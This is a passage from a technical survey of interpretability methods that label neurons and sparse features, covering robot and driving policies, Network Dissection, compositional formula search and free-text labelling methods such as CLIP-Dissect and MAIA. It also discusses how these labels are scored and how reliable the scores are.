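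The labels also depend on which quantities the tree is given. A neuron that responds to shadows on the road would still be described by heading and offset. Because a car that is right of the centre usually has to steer left, "right of centre" and "steer left" may fit a neuron equally well. Wang and colleagues did not remove or change any driving neurons to separate these two labels. The Maze agent's channel 73 had the same ambiguity until researchers moved the cheese.

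### From channels to sparse features

By 2026, the leading robot policies were largely transformers. A transformer divides an image into patches, represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token, and exchanges information between tokens at every layer. Vision-language-action (VLA) models add tokens for a written instruction and output the robot's movements. Researchers who study these models mostly label sparse autoencoder features instead of single neurons. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses such features to compare VLA models with world-action models, which also represent imagined future observations.

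The same change has begun in driving. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, suppressed features associated with mistakes in transformer-based driving models. Without retraining, the models became better at avoiding collisions and obeying traffic lights. The paper notes that researchers rarely try to interpret these models' internal activations, and Motzkus and Bernhard knew of no other work that extracts concepts from them. Three months later, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, also believed they were the first to apply sparse autoencoders to driving policies.

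The driving model that Gagvani and colleagues studied receives the route as an input, so it is not very impressive that four groups of its features together reveal with 98.3% accuracy whether the route goes left, right or straight on. The camera image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, and its interactions with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%. When the researchers edited the image to change a traffic light or add a stop sign and left the other inputs alone, particular features changed consistently, which is better evidence that some features respond to the camera image. Mini and colleagues used a similar method when they removed the cheese from a maze.

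### Naming features of robot policies

In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) tested feature labels more strictly than most work on policies does. They studied three VLA models: OpenVLA, LingBot-VLA and π0.5. In OpenVLA, they trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on a layer that represents each token with 4,096 numbers. About 40 to 50 features were active per token.

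Before looking at any feature, the researchers fixed a list of concepts. Some describe the present state, such as "bowl grasped", and others the next action, such as "gripper closing next". They named a feature after a concept if the concept was true at least 90% of the times the feature was active, and the feature was active in at least 5% of the cases where the concept was true. The name then had to meet the same standard on new recordings. For OpenVLA, these included starting positions and a task that they had not used to train the autoencoder or choose the names.

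The first threshold requires a feature to respond selectively, and the second requires it to respond at all. The second is so low that a feature called "bowl grasped" may be inactive for 95% of the time the robot is holding the bowl.

For comparison, the researchers applied the rule to single numbers in the tokens, which are the closest equivalent to neurons here, and to random directions. In OpenVLA, neither these nor the neurons in its feed-forward layers earned any names. In the other two models, the difference was smaller:

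| Model and task | Concepts named by features | By single numbers | By random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 37–39 | 22–29 | 14 |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 16–23 | 12–14 | 12 |
| π0.5, four simulated tasks | 42–53 | 13–16 | 8–11 |

Single numbers in a transformer can sometimes be labelled, especially near the output, where many directions track the upcoming movement. But in the bell task, random directions received nearly as many labels as single numbers did, which suggests that some concepts are easy to match under this labelling rule.

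To test whether the policy uses the features, Ahmed and colleagues held one feature at 1.5 times its highest recorded activation while OpenVLA controlled a simulated arm. For 12 of 14 movement concepts, the share of steps in which the arm moved in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. Other features and random directions had almost no effect. The effect may be different in ordinary operation, as with the extreme values in Heist.

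In π0.5, changing the features moved the arm along the correct axis but in the wrong direction. When the researchers raised the feature named "+x", the share of steps along +x fell from 36% to 6%. They maintain that the name is correct because the feature is active when the arm is about to move that way. But the name would mislead anyone who used it to predict the effect of changing the feature.

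### What the features reveal about failures

Ahmed and colleagues also built a monitor that tracks how long the named features stay active and how often they switch on and off. In one failed attempt to pick up a bowl, "gripper closing next" became active early, while "gripper near the bowl" and "bowl grasped" never did. The monitor can therefore show that the policy selected the closing action too soon, which a camera recording alone would not reveal.

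The monitor detected failures about as well as one that used all of the layer's activations. For π0.5 in simulation, the AUC was 0.991 with named features and 0.988 with all activations. But the monitor with named features raised false alarms in 3% of successful attempts instead of 6%, and it detected failures a median of 10 steps after they began instead of 25.

The explanations were much less reliable than the alarms. A language model turned the monitor's record into a short diagnosis, but it identified the correct type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases. A simple rule using the same record did about as well, so the list of concepts seems not to distinguish the types of failure well enough.

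Results on a physical robot were also weaker. With π0.5 controlling a real arm, the AUC was 0.70 for placing a pot and its lid on a stove and 0.60 for stacking cups, and neither result was clearly better than chance. The operator stopped failing attempts after about two seconds, so the monitor had little to detect. The best variant still detected 8 of 11 stove failures with one false alarm.

Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, worked in the opposite direction, first finding features that predict failure and then interpreting them. They recorded 500 attempts by OpenVLA at ten simulated tasks, about half of them successful. Of the 30 attempts with the strongest activity in feature 480, 29 failed. In many of these, the arm had nearly stopped close to the object. But in a task with a microwave, the same feature was active while the arm held or moved a mug near the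 open door, so "stalled arm" doesn't describe every case in which the feature is active.

Three other features also had 29 failures among their top 30 attempts, but all of those attempts came from one task, putting two coffee pots on a stove. OpenVLA succeeded at that task only 12% of the time, so 30 attempts chosen at random would include about 26 failures. These features may simply respond to something in that task's scene. Feature 480 is more convincing because its top attempts cover four tasks. However, Rogers and colleagues didn't test whether changing its activation would make the arm start moving again, and they describe such features as markers of failure, not causes.

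## Network Dissection: matching neurons to a list of image concepts

Ahmed and colleagues used a fixed list of concepts and a numerical rule to choose which features of a robot policy to name. Network Dissection introduced this kind of labelling for convolutional image classifiers in 2017. A program compares each neuron's activation map with the outlines of more than a thousand known concepts and picks the best match, so nobody has to inspect the neurons one by one. The same rule determines which neurons stay unlabelled. Most of the evidence about the method comes from photograph classifiers.

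### From activation map to score

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) starts with Broden, a collection of photographs with labels for 1,197 scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. People had outlined the exact pixels of most objects and parts, which gives a mask for each concept in each photograph. Scene and texture labels cover the whole photograph, and a program assigned the colour labels.

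To label a neuron, the program runs the network on the photographs and records all of the neuron's activations. It then finds the threshold T that only 0.5% of them exceed. Each neuron has its own threshold, so neurons with weak and strong activations end up with the same share of active positions. Next, the program enlarges the activation map to the size of the mask by interpolation and marks every pixel where it reaches T. Finally, it compares the marked pixels M with the mask L of each concept:

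IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

This is the intersection over union, the number of pixels in both M and L divided by the number in at least one of them. The sums run over all photographs that have labels of the same kind, such as materials.

Suppose a neuron in a game-playing network is active on 120 pixels, the coin masks cover 100 pixels, and the two overlap on 80. The union is 120 + 100 − 80 = 140 pixels, so the score is 80/140 = 0.57. A perfect match scores 1. The 40 active pixels outside the coins and the 20 coin pixels that the neuron misses both lower the score, so the score reflects both whether the neuron responds to coins and whether it responds selectively.

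The neuron's label is the concept with the highest score, provided that the score is above 0.04. Otherwise the neuron has no label.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) later applied the method to VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They marked the top 1% of activations and used 1,825 concepts. They also replaced the hand-drawn masks with masks from a segmentation network, which predicts the concept each pixel shows. This allows the use of unannotated photographs, but the predicted masks are rough. Those for objects have an average IoU of only 23.4% with the correct masks, so even a neuron that outlined an object perfectly could get a low score.

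### What a score of 0.04 requires

How strict a threshold of 0.04 is depends on the size of the concept. Let the neuron's marked pixels have a total area of 1 and the concept's masks a total area of s. If a share q of the marked pixels lies on the concept, the score is q/(1 + s − q).

| Concept's area relative to the neuron's | Best possible score | Share of marked pixels that must lie on the concept |
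|---|---|---|
| 1/30 | 0.033 | Cannot pass |
| 1 | 1.00 | 8% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 23% |
| 20 | 0.05 | 81% |
| 30 | 0.033 | Cannot pass |

A neuron can therefore get the label "lamp" even if 92% of its marked pixels fall on other things, as long as lamps cover about as much area as those marked pixels. For a concept that covers 20 times as much area, such as trees or sky, the same score means the neuron is highly selective. When the program marks 0.5% of all pixels, no neuron can get the label of a concept that covers more than 12.5% or less than 0.02% of the pixels, however well it detects the concept. The real limits differ somewhat because the score is calculated without photographs that lack the relevant kind of label.

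Zhou and colleagues report that using a different IoU threshold changes the number of labelled neurons but not the ranking of networks. This supports their comparisons between networks, but it doesn't help determine whether a particular neuron is a detector.

### Labelled and unlabelled neurons by layer

MIT CSAIL, where the method originated, has published score lists for AlexNet, an early classifier with five convolutional layers. The lists label a neuron if it matches a concept with an IoU of at least 0.04. In the first layer of a network trained on ImageNet, 13 of 96 neurons have labels, covering 7 concepts. In the third layer of a network trained on scenes, 101 of 384 neurons have labels, covering 38 concepts. In the fifth layer of a scene-trained network, 99 of 256 neurons have labels, covering 61 concepts. That leaves 86%, 74% and 61% of the neurons in these layers without a label.

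The choice of cut-off matters a lot in the first layer. Of the 13 labelled neurons, six match textures, six match colours, and one matches "sky". Two more neurons, whose best match is "banded", fall just below the cut-off, with scores that round to 0.04. A cut-off of 0.015 would give 80 labelled neurons, but many of the new labels would be poor. For example, the best match for four neurons is "ball pit", although an activation in AlexNet's first layer depends on only 11×11 pixels. These neurons probably respond to strong colours.

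Broden has no entry for "edge at 45 degrees", so an edge detector gets the nearest texture label, such as "striped" or "chequered", or no label. Zhou and colleagues warn that a neuron will score badly if it matches a concept missing from the list, even one that people would recognise at once.

The researchers also compared the program's labels with human descriptions. People described AlexNet's neurons by looking at the image patches that activated them most, and other people judged whether the descriptions were valid. Raters then voted on whether the program's labels matched the patches.

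| Layer | Neurons | With a valid human description | Colours, textures, materials | Parts, objects, scenes | Votes in favour of the program's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 55 | 2 | 37% |
| 2 | 256 | 126 | 100 | 26 | 56% |
| 3 | 384 | 247 | 110 | 137 | 54% |
| 4 | 384 | 258 | 100 | 158 | 59% |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 43 | 151 | 71% |

In the fifth layer, people found valid descriptions for 194 neurons, while 99 passed the program's test. If both figures refer to the same scene-trained network, as they seem to, people accepted descriptions for at least 95 neurons that the program left unlabelled. The program's labels were least convincing in the first layer, where raters gave 82% of their votes to the human descriptions. In the fourth layer, people labelled one neuron "windows", while the program labelled it "chequered".

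In VGG-16, the neurons of the last convolutional layer match 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The neurons two layers earlier match 28 objects, 25 parts, 9 materials and 8 colours. These figures count distinct concepts, and several neurons often match the same concept.

The number of labelled neurons can be misleading on its own. MIT CSAIL's *166/384 units covering 20 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* lists the labelled neurons in the fourth layer of a network after 1,108 training steps. Nearly half of the layer's neurons already had a label, but at least the first 19 on the list were all labelled "grass". Zhou and colleagues found that detectors for objects and parts begin to emerge only after about 10,000 steps, so the early "grass" neurons probably respond to something simpler, such as a green or finely textured area. Zhou and colleagues instead compare networks by the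 number of distinct concepts, because it better reflects the concepts' variety and coverage.

The training task also affects which concepts neurons detect. Networks that learned without human labels, for example by predicting how the camera had moved, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network that learned to add colour to grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, as expected, since its input contained no colour. A policy's neurons may likewise match few of the objects in a list made for photographs, depending on what the policy's task requires it to detect.

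### Rotating the activation space

Labels for single neurons would mean little if any random mixture of neurons matched concepts just as well. To test this, Zhou and colleagues multiplied the 256 activations at each position of AlexNet's fifth layer by a random rotation matrix Q. If f(x) is the layer's output and g is the rest of the network, the rotated activations are r = Qf(x). The later layers can undo the rotation exactly, because

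g(Qᵀr) = g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x))

The rotated layer contains the same information, but each of its channels is a mixture of all 256 neurons. The number of distinct concepts that matched a channel fell by 80%, and partial rotations produced smaller drops. The rotation barely changed accuracy, which reached 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with the rotated ones when the researchers retrained the later layers.

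The neurons in this layer therefore match concepts much better than arbitrary directions do. But in the Sokoban agent's encoder, no nonlinear step follows the neurons, so nothing distinguishes them from their mixtures.

But some mixtures still reach the 0.04 threshold. According to MIT CSAIL's *49/384 units covering 17 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, 13% of the channels in a fully rotated fourth layer received a label. At least eleven of them matched "grid", with scores up to 0.17. A label such as "grid" is evidently easy to get, so a researcher should compare each neuron's score with the scores for the same concept after rotation, as well as with the 0.04 threshold.

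### What happens when neurons are missing

Bau and colleagues tested what VGG-16 uses its neurons for by setting their outputs to zero. For each kind of scene, they ranked the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer by how much zeroing each one reduced the network's accuracy at telling that scene from all others. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Neurons removed | "Ski resort" against other scenes | All 365 scenes |
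|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for "ski resort" | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing the four neurons most important for ski resorts reduced that scene's score to 64.0%. Those neurons were labeled snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing the 20 most important neurons for each scene reduced its score to 53.0% on average.

This shows that a few neurons matter for each scene, but Bau and colleagues selected those neurons by importance and looked at their labels afterwards. To test a label, they would have needed to select neurons labelled "snow" and predict which scenes the network would recognise less accurately without them. Hilton and colleagues ran this kind of test with buzzsaws in CoinRun. Bau and colleagues did something similar with a network that generates pictures of churches. Removing the 20 neurons that best matched "tree"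 reduced the area of trees in the pictures by 53.3% and left the buildings intact.

Neurons that were important for many scenes also tended to match concepts better. Unlabelled neurons in VGG-16 were therefore more likely to matter for only one scene or none, but this tendency doesn't justify ignoring a particular neuron because it has no label.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that even the best examples of labelled neurons have low scores. The highest score among the examples that Bau, Zhou and colleagues show in *Network Dissection* is 0.293. A neuron with a low score can still be a useful detector, because its blurry activation map may be in the right place without matching the object's outline. Neuron 150 in VGG-16 scores only 0.09 for "airplane", but its peak activation alone separates ImageNet's two aeroplane classes from the other classes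 with 85.6% balanced accuracy, a measure that gives equal weight to aeroplanes and everything else.

That figure also makes the neuron seem more selective than it is. Suppose the neuron misses 14.4% of the aeroplanes and responds to 14.4% of the other photographs. Because about 2 in 1,000 ImageNet photographs belong to the aeroplane classes, only about one in 85 photographs above the threshold would show an aeroplane. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) found the same kind of problem in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. Neurons that Network Dissection had labelled as object detectors in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1) missed many of the objects and responded to many other things.

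### Formulas instead of single concepts

A neuron that responds to two different things gets a low score for each. For example, the coin feature in CoinRun responds to coins and to a white speed square in the corner. Suppose it is active on 60 of 100 coin pixels, 60 of 70 white-square pixels, and nowhere else. Its score is 60/160 = 0.38 for "coin" and 60/130 = 0.46 for "white square". For "coin OR white square", the combined mask has 170 pixels, so the score is 120/170 = 0.71.

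Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, turned this idea into an automatic search. They allowed formulas with AND, OR and NOT, so that "water AND NOT blue" covers the water pixels that aren't blue. There are too many formulas to try them all, so they used beam search. The program scores each concept on its own, keeps the ten best, combines each of these with every concept, keeps the ten best of the results, and repeats until the formulas reach a maximum length.

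They applied this to the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 scene classifier. The average score rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. One neuron scored 0.05 as "bullring" but 0.17 with a ten-concept formula that covers various sports fields and excludes football fields, so "bullring" was far too narrow a label.

Some increase in score is inevitable, because the search replaces a shorter formula with a longer one only if the longer one scores higher. Having more possible formulas also makes it more likely that one will fit chance patterns in the photographs. Running the same search on a rotated layer would show how much of the increase also occurs for arbitrary mixtures of neurons.

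Mu and Andreas then inspected the formulas for 128 neurons. They judged that 69% of the neurons had learned a meaningful combination, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts. One neuron detects vertical rails, but its formula is "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" because Broden has no label for vertical rails. A long formula can therefore mean either that a neuron is polysemantic or that the list lacks the right concept, and a person has to look at the images to tell which.

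### Better searches

Beam search can discard a partial formula that would have led to the best one. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, introduced the first practical search that is certain to find the highest-scoring formula up to a given length, among formulas built by adding one concept at a time. For every unfinished formula, the program calculates the highest score it could still reach and the score it is guaranteed to reach. If a formula's highest score is below another's guaranteed score, the program can drop it without evaluating any of its extensions.

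With up to three concepts per formula, beam search missed the best formula for 9% of the neurons in a ResNet, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet. The loss in score was small. For the ResNet neurons where it missed, the average score was 0.073 with beam search's formulas and 0.077 with the best ones. The labels can still change considerably, since most of the better formulas contain different concepts.

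Two formulas can have the same score but different meanings. Beam search labelled one neuron "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms. No photograph in the collection shows a ball pit in a dining room, so nothing supports this part of the label. The new search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". Ordinary CoinRun levels couldn't test a formula about coins away from walls either.

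*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) finds formulas for several ranges of activation instead of only the highest. This would suit the Heist agent, where a channel's moderate and negative values also carry information. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) removes the need for a fixed list of annotated concepts. Other methods label neurons with free text.

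### A concept list for a policy

*CoSy* (2024) notes that formula labels need masks. People have to spend a lot of time drawing masks for photographs, but a game's program places every object on the screen, so it can also produce an exact mask for every frame.

Games also tend to have short concept lists, which speed up the search. La Rosa and Gilpin's search took 0.08 seconds per neuron on street photographs with 25 concepts that never overlap, but 96 minutes with Broden's many overlapping concepts. Objects in a simple game rarely overlap, so the optimal formula would be quick to find as long as the list contains only objects.

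For a policy, the concept list needs to include objects, states such as "oxygen is low" or "the figure is moving right", and events such as "the figure dies within ten frames". If the list had only boxes, walls and targets, most of the Sokoban agent's channels would have had no label or the wrong one.

States such as low oxygen also need a different kind of score, because they are properties of the whole frame. The mask for low oxygen would cover every pixel of every frame in which oxygen is low. If oxygen is low in 30% of frames and the program marks 0.5% of pixels, even a perfect detector can score at most 0.5/30 = 0.017. It makes more sense to compare whole frames, checking whether the neuron is active anywhere in the frame when oxygen is low. Objects and planned moves should still be compared position by position, because the network uses their locations.

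### Concepts from the value function

In *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025) applied formula labels to neurons in agents that play Lunar Lander and Blackjack. The agents' networks are fully connected and receive numbers, such as the craft's height or the player's total, instead of images. Each neuron has one activation per state, so the researchers calculated the score over states instead of pixels.

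A number such as height doesn't come with ready-made concepts. To create some, the researchers cut its range into intervals at the points where the agent's value estimate changes most. For each possible cut, the program calculates how much the cut reduces the variance of the values:

reduction = Var(all) − [share below · Var(below) + share above · Var(above)]

Suppose four states, in order of height, have values of 20, 20, 10 and 10. Their variance is 25. A cut in the middle reduces the variance by 25, because it leaves none on either side. A cut after the first state reduces it by only 8.3, so the program cuts in the middle. For Lunar Lander, the researchers chose four intervals per quantity, with cuts for height at 0.52, 0.91 and 1.37.

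These cuts are less arbitrary than ones a person might choose, but they depend on a state's value rather than the action it requires. A craft to the left of the landing pad and one equally far to the right may have the same value but need opposite engines. The method did place a cut near the centre, at −0.02, but it isn't guaranteed to separate equally good states that require different actions.

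The neuron that detects both legs on the ground scored 0.984. In the Blackjack agent, neuron 28 matched totals from 17 to 21 with a score of 0.92, and its weights favoured "stick" over "hit". Jiang and colleagues analysed only neurons that were active in at least 5% of states, so a detector for a rare emergency would not appear in their results. They chose small networks partly because the scores fell as the layers became wider.

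Jiang and colleagues tested the labels by changing the state. When they replaced a total of 20 with 14, neuron 28 became inactive and the agent switched from "stick" to "hit". This shows only that both the neuron and the action depend on the total, although Jiang and colleagues consider it causal evidence. Any competent Blackjack player would make the same switch, with or without such a neuron. Setting neuron 28 to zero while keeping the total at 20 would test whether the agent relies on the neuron.

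### Formulas that fit almost everything

A formula with many ORs can cover most states, which raises the question of whether it would score well by chance. Suppose a neuron is active in a share a of all cases, a formula is true in a share c, and the two are unrelated. They coincide in a share ac of cases, so the expected score is

ac / (a + c − ac)

| Neuron active | Formula true | Score by chance |
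|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10% | 0.005 |
| 0.5% | 90% | 0.005 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.33 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.47 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |

For photographs, the program marks only the top 0.5% of activations, so even a formula that is always true scores just 0.005. Breadth therefore can't explain the sports-field neuron's score of 0.17, although the search may still have fitted chance patterns in the data.

Jiang and colleagues instead count a neuron as active whenever its activation is above zero, which can be true in most states. An always-true formula then scores exactly a, so a neuron active 90% of the time scores 0.90 with a label that contains no information. Mu and Andreas found a similar case in a model that compares pairs of sentences, also using a threshold of zero. One neuron scored 0.586 with a formula that mainly requires the first sentence to contain a noun and excludes a few words, such as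 "sleeping". They marked the neuron as "unclear" despite the high score.

Some of Jiang and colleagues' labels have the same weakness. Blackjack neuron 6 scored 0.89 with "not 9, not 10 and not 11". This formula is true of about 88% of opening hands, because the first two cards add up to 9, 10 or 11 in only about 12%. The label may still be informative, because if the neuron were always active, the search could have found a broader formula with a higher score. But we can't tell how much of the 0.89 depends on the three excluded totals without knowing how often neuron 6 is active.

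Lunar Lander neuron 41 scored 0.999 with a formula of five conditions, and Jiang and colleagues interpret the neuron as a detector of "high-energy" states. But a craft hovering just above the pad can also satisfy the formula, because it is enough for the right leg to be off the ground and the horizontal speed to be between −0.34 and 0.48. The formula covers most of the flight, and "right leg off the ground" might fit the neuron nearly as well.

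A simple check is to calculate the score for the inactive states too. Suppose a neuron is active in 900 of 1,000 states, and its formula is true in 890 of these and in 60 of the other 100. The usual score is 890/960 = 0.93, barely above the 0.90 that an always-true formula would get. The neuron is inactive in 100 states, the formula is false in 50, and both are true in 40, so the score for inactivity is 40/110 = 0.36. The formula is therefore a poor guide to when this neuron is inactive, despite its usual score of 0.93.

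## Labelling neurons with free text and testing the labels

Network Dissection can only choose labels from a fixed list of concepts. Since 2022, researchers have avoided such lists by using models trained on images and text to write the labels. Nobody has drawn masks for a phrase like "grass near animals", so these labels are harder to check, and researchers also needed new ways to test them. Almost all of this work deals with networks trained on photographs, not with policies.

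### Captioning the strongest regions

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which writes a caption for each neuron. MILAN collects the 15 images that activate the neuron most and marks the regions where the activation is above the neuron's 99th percentile. A captioning model then describes what the marked regions have in common. To train this model, the researchers showed people such image sets for about 20,000 neurons from seven networks. Three people described each neuron.

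The most probable caption is often a vague one that would suit many neurons. MILAN therefore scores a description d by

log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

where p(d | E) is the estimated probability that a person would describe the marked regions E as d, and p(d) is the probability of that description for any neuron. The researchers set λ to 0.2. Suppose people would call a set of regions "animals" with probability 0.10 and "grass near animals" with probability 0.08, but use the first phrase for 5% of all neurons and the second for 0.01%. With natural logarithms, "animals" scores −1.70 and "grass near animals" scores −0.68, so the more specific phrase wins.

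On networks left out of its training, MILAN produced labels closer in meaning to human descriptions than Network Dissection did, scoring 0.31–0.38 against 0.21–0.25, where 1 is a perfect match. MILAN's mistakes included calling brass instruments noodle dishes and missing the cupcakes in a neuron for dog faces and cupcakes. All seven networks had learned from ImageNet or Places365, and *CoSy* points out that needing human descriptions limits MILAN on other kinds of task.

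### Matching activations to words

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labels neurons without needing human descriptions of them. It uses CLIP, an image network and a text network trained together on captioned pictures. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers, and training makes the lists similar for a picture and its own caption.

CLIP-Dissect first calculates how well every image in a collection matches every candidate word. It then runs the same images through the network under study and records each neuron's average activation over its map. Finally, it labels each neuron with the word that best matches the images that activate it. The labels still come from a list, usually the 20,000 most common English words, but nobody has to annotate images with them.

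The best of the scores that Oikarinen and Weng compared is

score(t) = Σ_x log[1 + w_x · (p(t | x) − 1)] − λ log p(t)

where w_x is the probability that image x is among those that activate the neuron most, and p(t | x) is the probability, calculated with CLIP, that the word t describes x. Suppose three images have weights of 1, 0.5 and 0. "Coin" fits them with probabilities 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, and "gold" with 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. The terms in square brackets are 0.8, 0.8 and 1 for "coin", with a product of 0.64, and 0.5, 0.95 and 1 for "gold", with a product of 0.475. If the two words are equally common, "coin" wins although "gold" fits two of the three images better. An image with a weight of zero has no influence on the label.

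CLIP-Dissect labelled all neurons in five layers of a ResNet-50 classifier in four minutes. On average, its descriptions were a good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen neurons. Each neuron in a classifier's last layer stands for a known class, so the correct label is known. CLIP-Dissect found the exact class name for 58% of the last-layer neurons it was tested on, compared with 44% for Network Dissection using the same candidate labels.

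### Letting a language model run experiments

MILAN and CLIP-Dissect each examine a fixed set of images once. MAIA, a 2024 system, instead runs a series of experiments using a language model that can process images. The model writes short programs that use tools to find the 15 images that activate a neuron most strongly, generate new images from a description, edit images, and measure the neuron's response to each. If a neuron seems to respond to bow ties on dogs, for example, the model can generate a child with a bow tie or replace the dog's bow tie with a plain shirt. It then revises its hypothesis and tests again.

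To test MAIA, its developers built artificial neurons with known labels. Human judges preferred MAIA's label to MILAN's in 73% of comparisons. But MAIA sometimes looked only for evidence that confirmed its first guess, or relied on too few images, so it still needed supervision.

MAIA is expensive to run. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports a cost of about $65 for 100 neurons of a ResNet-50, including a second attempt for about ten neurons that got no description at first. *AnyBottle* (2026) describes MAIA as impractical for thousands of sparse autoencoder features but affordable for a handful. Policy networks can be small enough that the cost doesn't matter. At the same price per neuron, labelling all 144 convolutional neurons in the reduced CoinRun network would cost less than $100.

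*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler loop. It starts from ImageNet's 1,000 class names and keeps a scoreboard of the five that activate the neuron most and five random ones. A small language model reads the scoreboard and proposes a new concept, and an image generator draws five pictures of it. The concept's score is the neuron's average activation on these pictures. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a broader concept that summarises the best three. For one neuron, the scoreboard began with "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the loop arrived at "weightlifting". On average, 25% of the winning labels were not among the original class names.

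### Testing labels with generated images

Generated images, which LINE uses to find labels, can also be used to test them. *CoSy* generates images from a label and compares the neuron's responses to them with its responses to a set of comparison images. The result is an AUC, which here is the probability that an image of the labelled concept activates the neuron more strongly than a comparison image.

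Zaigrajew and colleagues used this benchmark to compare LINE with CLIP-Dissect, INVERT (which builds logical formulas) and Describe-and-Dissect (which captions cropped parts of images and has a language model summarise the captions). They also calculated the correlation between a neuron's activations on real images and those images' similarity to the label, as scored by SigLIP, a model like CLIP. The table shows their results averaged over four convolutional classifiers, with 100 neurons from each.

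| Method | AUC on generated images | Correlation on real images |
|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.056 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.89 | 0.032 |
| INVERT | 0.84 | 0.033 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.83 | 0.058 |

LINE is clearly ahead on generated images, partly because LINE and the benchmark used the same image generator. With a different generator, LINE scored lower but still beat the other methods. On real images, LINE and Describe-and-Dissect are about equal for these convolutional networks. LINE has the higher overall correlation only when the comparison includes two transformers, and a bug affected Describe-and-Dissect's results on those.

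All the correlations are very low. A correlation of 0.056 means the label accounts for about 0.3% of the variation in the neuron's activation. SigLIP may be part of the reason, since its similarity scores also vary among images that have nothing to do with the label. But the labels also leave out much of what the neurons respond to. When Zaigrajew and colleagues described each neuron with several concepts from its scoreboard instead of one, the average correlation over all six networks rose from 0.047 to 0.072.

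A label can be incomplete and still get a nearly perfect AUC. For neuron 1277 of a ResNet-50, the label "geyser" scored 0.99. Yet the second concept on the neuron's scoreboard was "oxygen mask", and generated pictures of oxygen masks activated the neuron at 2.90 on average, well above its 99th percentile of 2.23. CLIP-Dissect's label for the same neuron, "fountains", also scored 0.99. Spray or mist might connect all three concepts, or the neuron may respond to unrelated things, but the AUC can't distinguish between these possibilities.

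Generated images can also test what lowers a neuron's activation. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) did this with models of neurons in macaque visual cortex. In area V4, images generated from descriptions of what should activate each neuron drove 96.1% of the neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images. Images of what should suppress them drove 97.6% below the 5th percentile. Random images did this for about 10%.

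### What the strongest activations leave out

Suppose we record a neuron's activation on 10,000 photographs. It is 10 on each of the 50 school buses, 4 on each of 700 other yellow objects, and zero on everything else. The neuron's 15 strongest images all show school buses, so a captioning method will probably label it "school bus". But school buses account for only 7% of the photographs that activate the neuron and 15% of its total activation.

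The next table compares this label with the correct one, "yellow object", and an overly broad one, "brightly coloured object". The last of these fits 3,000 of the photographs, including all the yellow ones.

| Score | "School bus" | "Yellow object" | "Brightly coloured object" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 15 strongest images that fit | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AUC | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Intersection over union | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
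| Correlation | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.41 |

All three labels pass if people only check them against the images that activate the neuron most strongly. The AUC rules out the broad label but not the narrow one, because school buses activate the neuron more than anything else does. The correct label scores highest on both intersection over union and correlation, because these also depend on the 700 photographs that activate the neuron more weakly.

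### Checking the scores

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) turned this kind of comparison into two general tests and applied them to 18 scores. Both tests start with neurons whose correct concept is known and a list of the inputs that fit each concept. The first test removes a random half of the inputs from the list, as if the label were too narrow. The second adds random inputs until the list is twice as long, as if the label were too broad. A useful score should fall in both tests. The table gives the percentage of real neurons for which the score fell.

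| Score | Label too narrow | Label too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Share of strongest inputs that fit | 99% | 0% |
| AUC as used in *CoSy* | 53% | 100% |
| Difference in average activation | 60% | 99% |
| Intersection over union | 94% | 100% |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% |
| Correlation, half the inputs chosen for strong activation | 88% | 60% |

Only five of the 18 scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, the F1 score and AUPRC, which is similar to AUC but suits rare concepts better. Most of the other scores failed because of rare concepts. If a neuron responds to ten images out of 1,000 and the label covers only five of them, the other five barely affect the AUC because they are so few among the remaining 995.

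The last row matters because researchers often save money by checking a label only on the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly, plus a random sample. This choice alone makes correlation fail as a score when it would otherwise pass.

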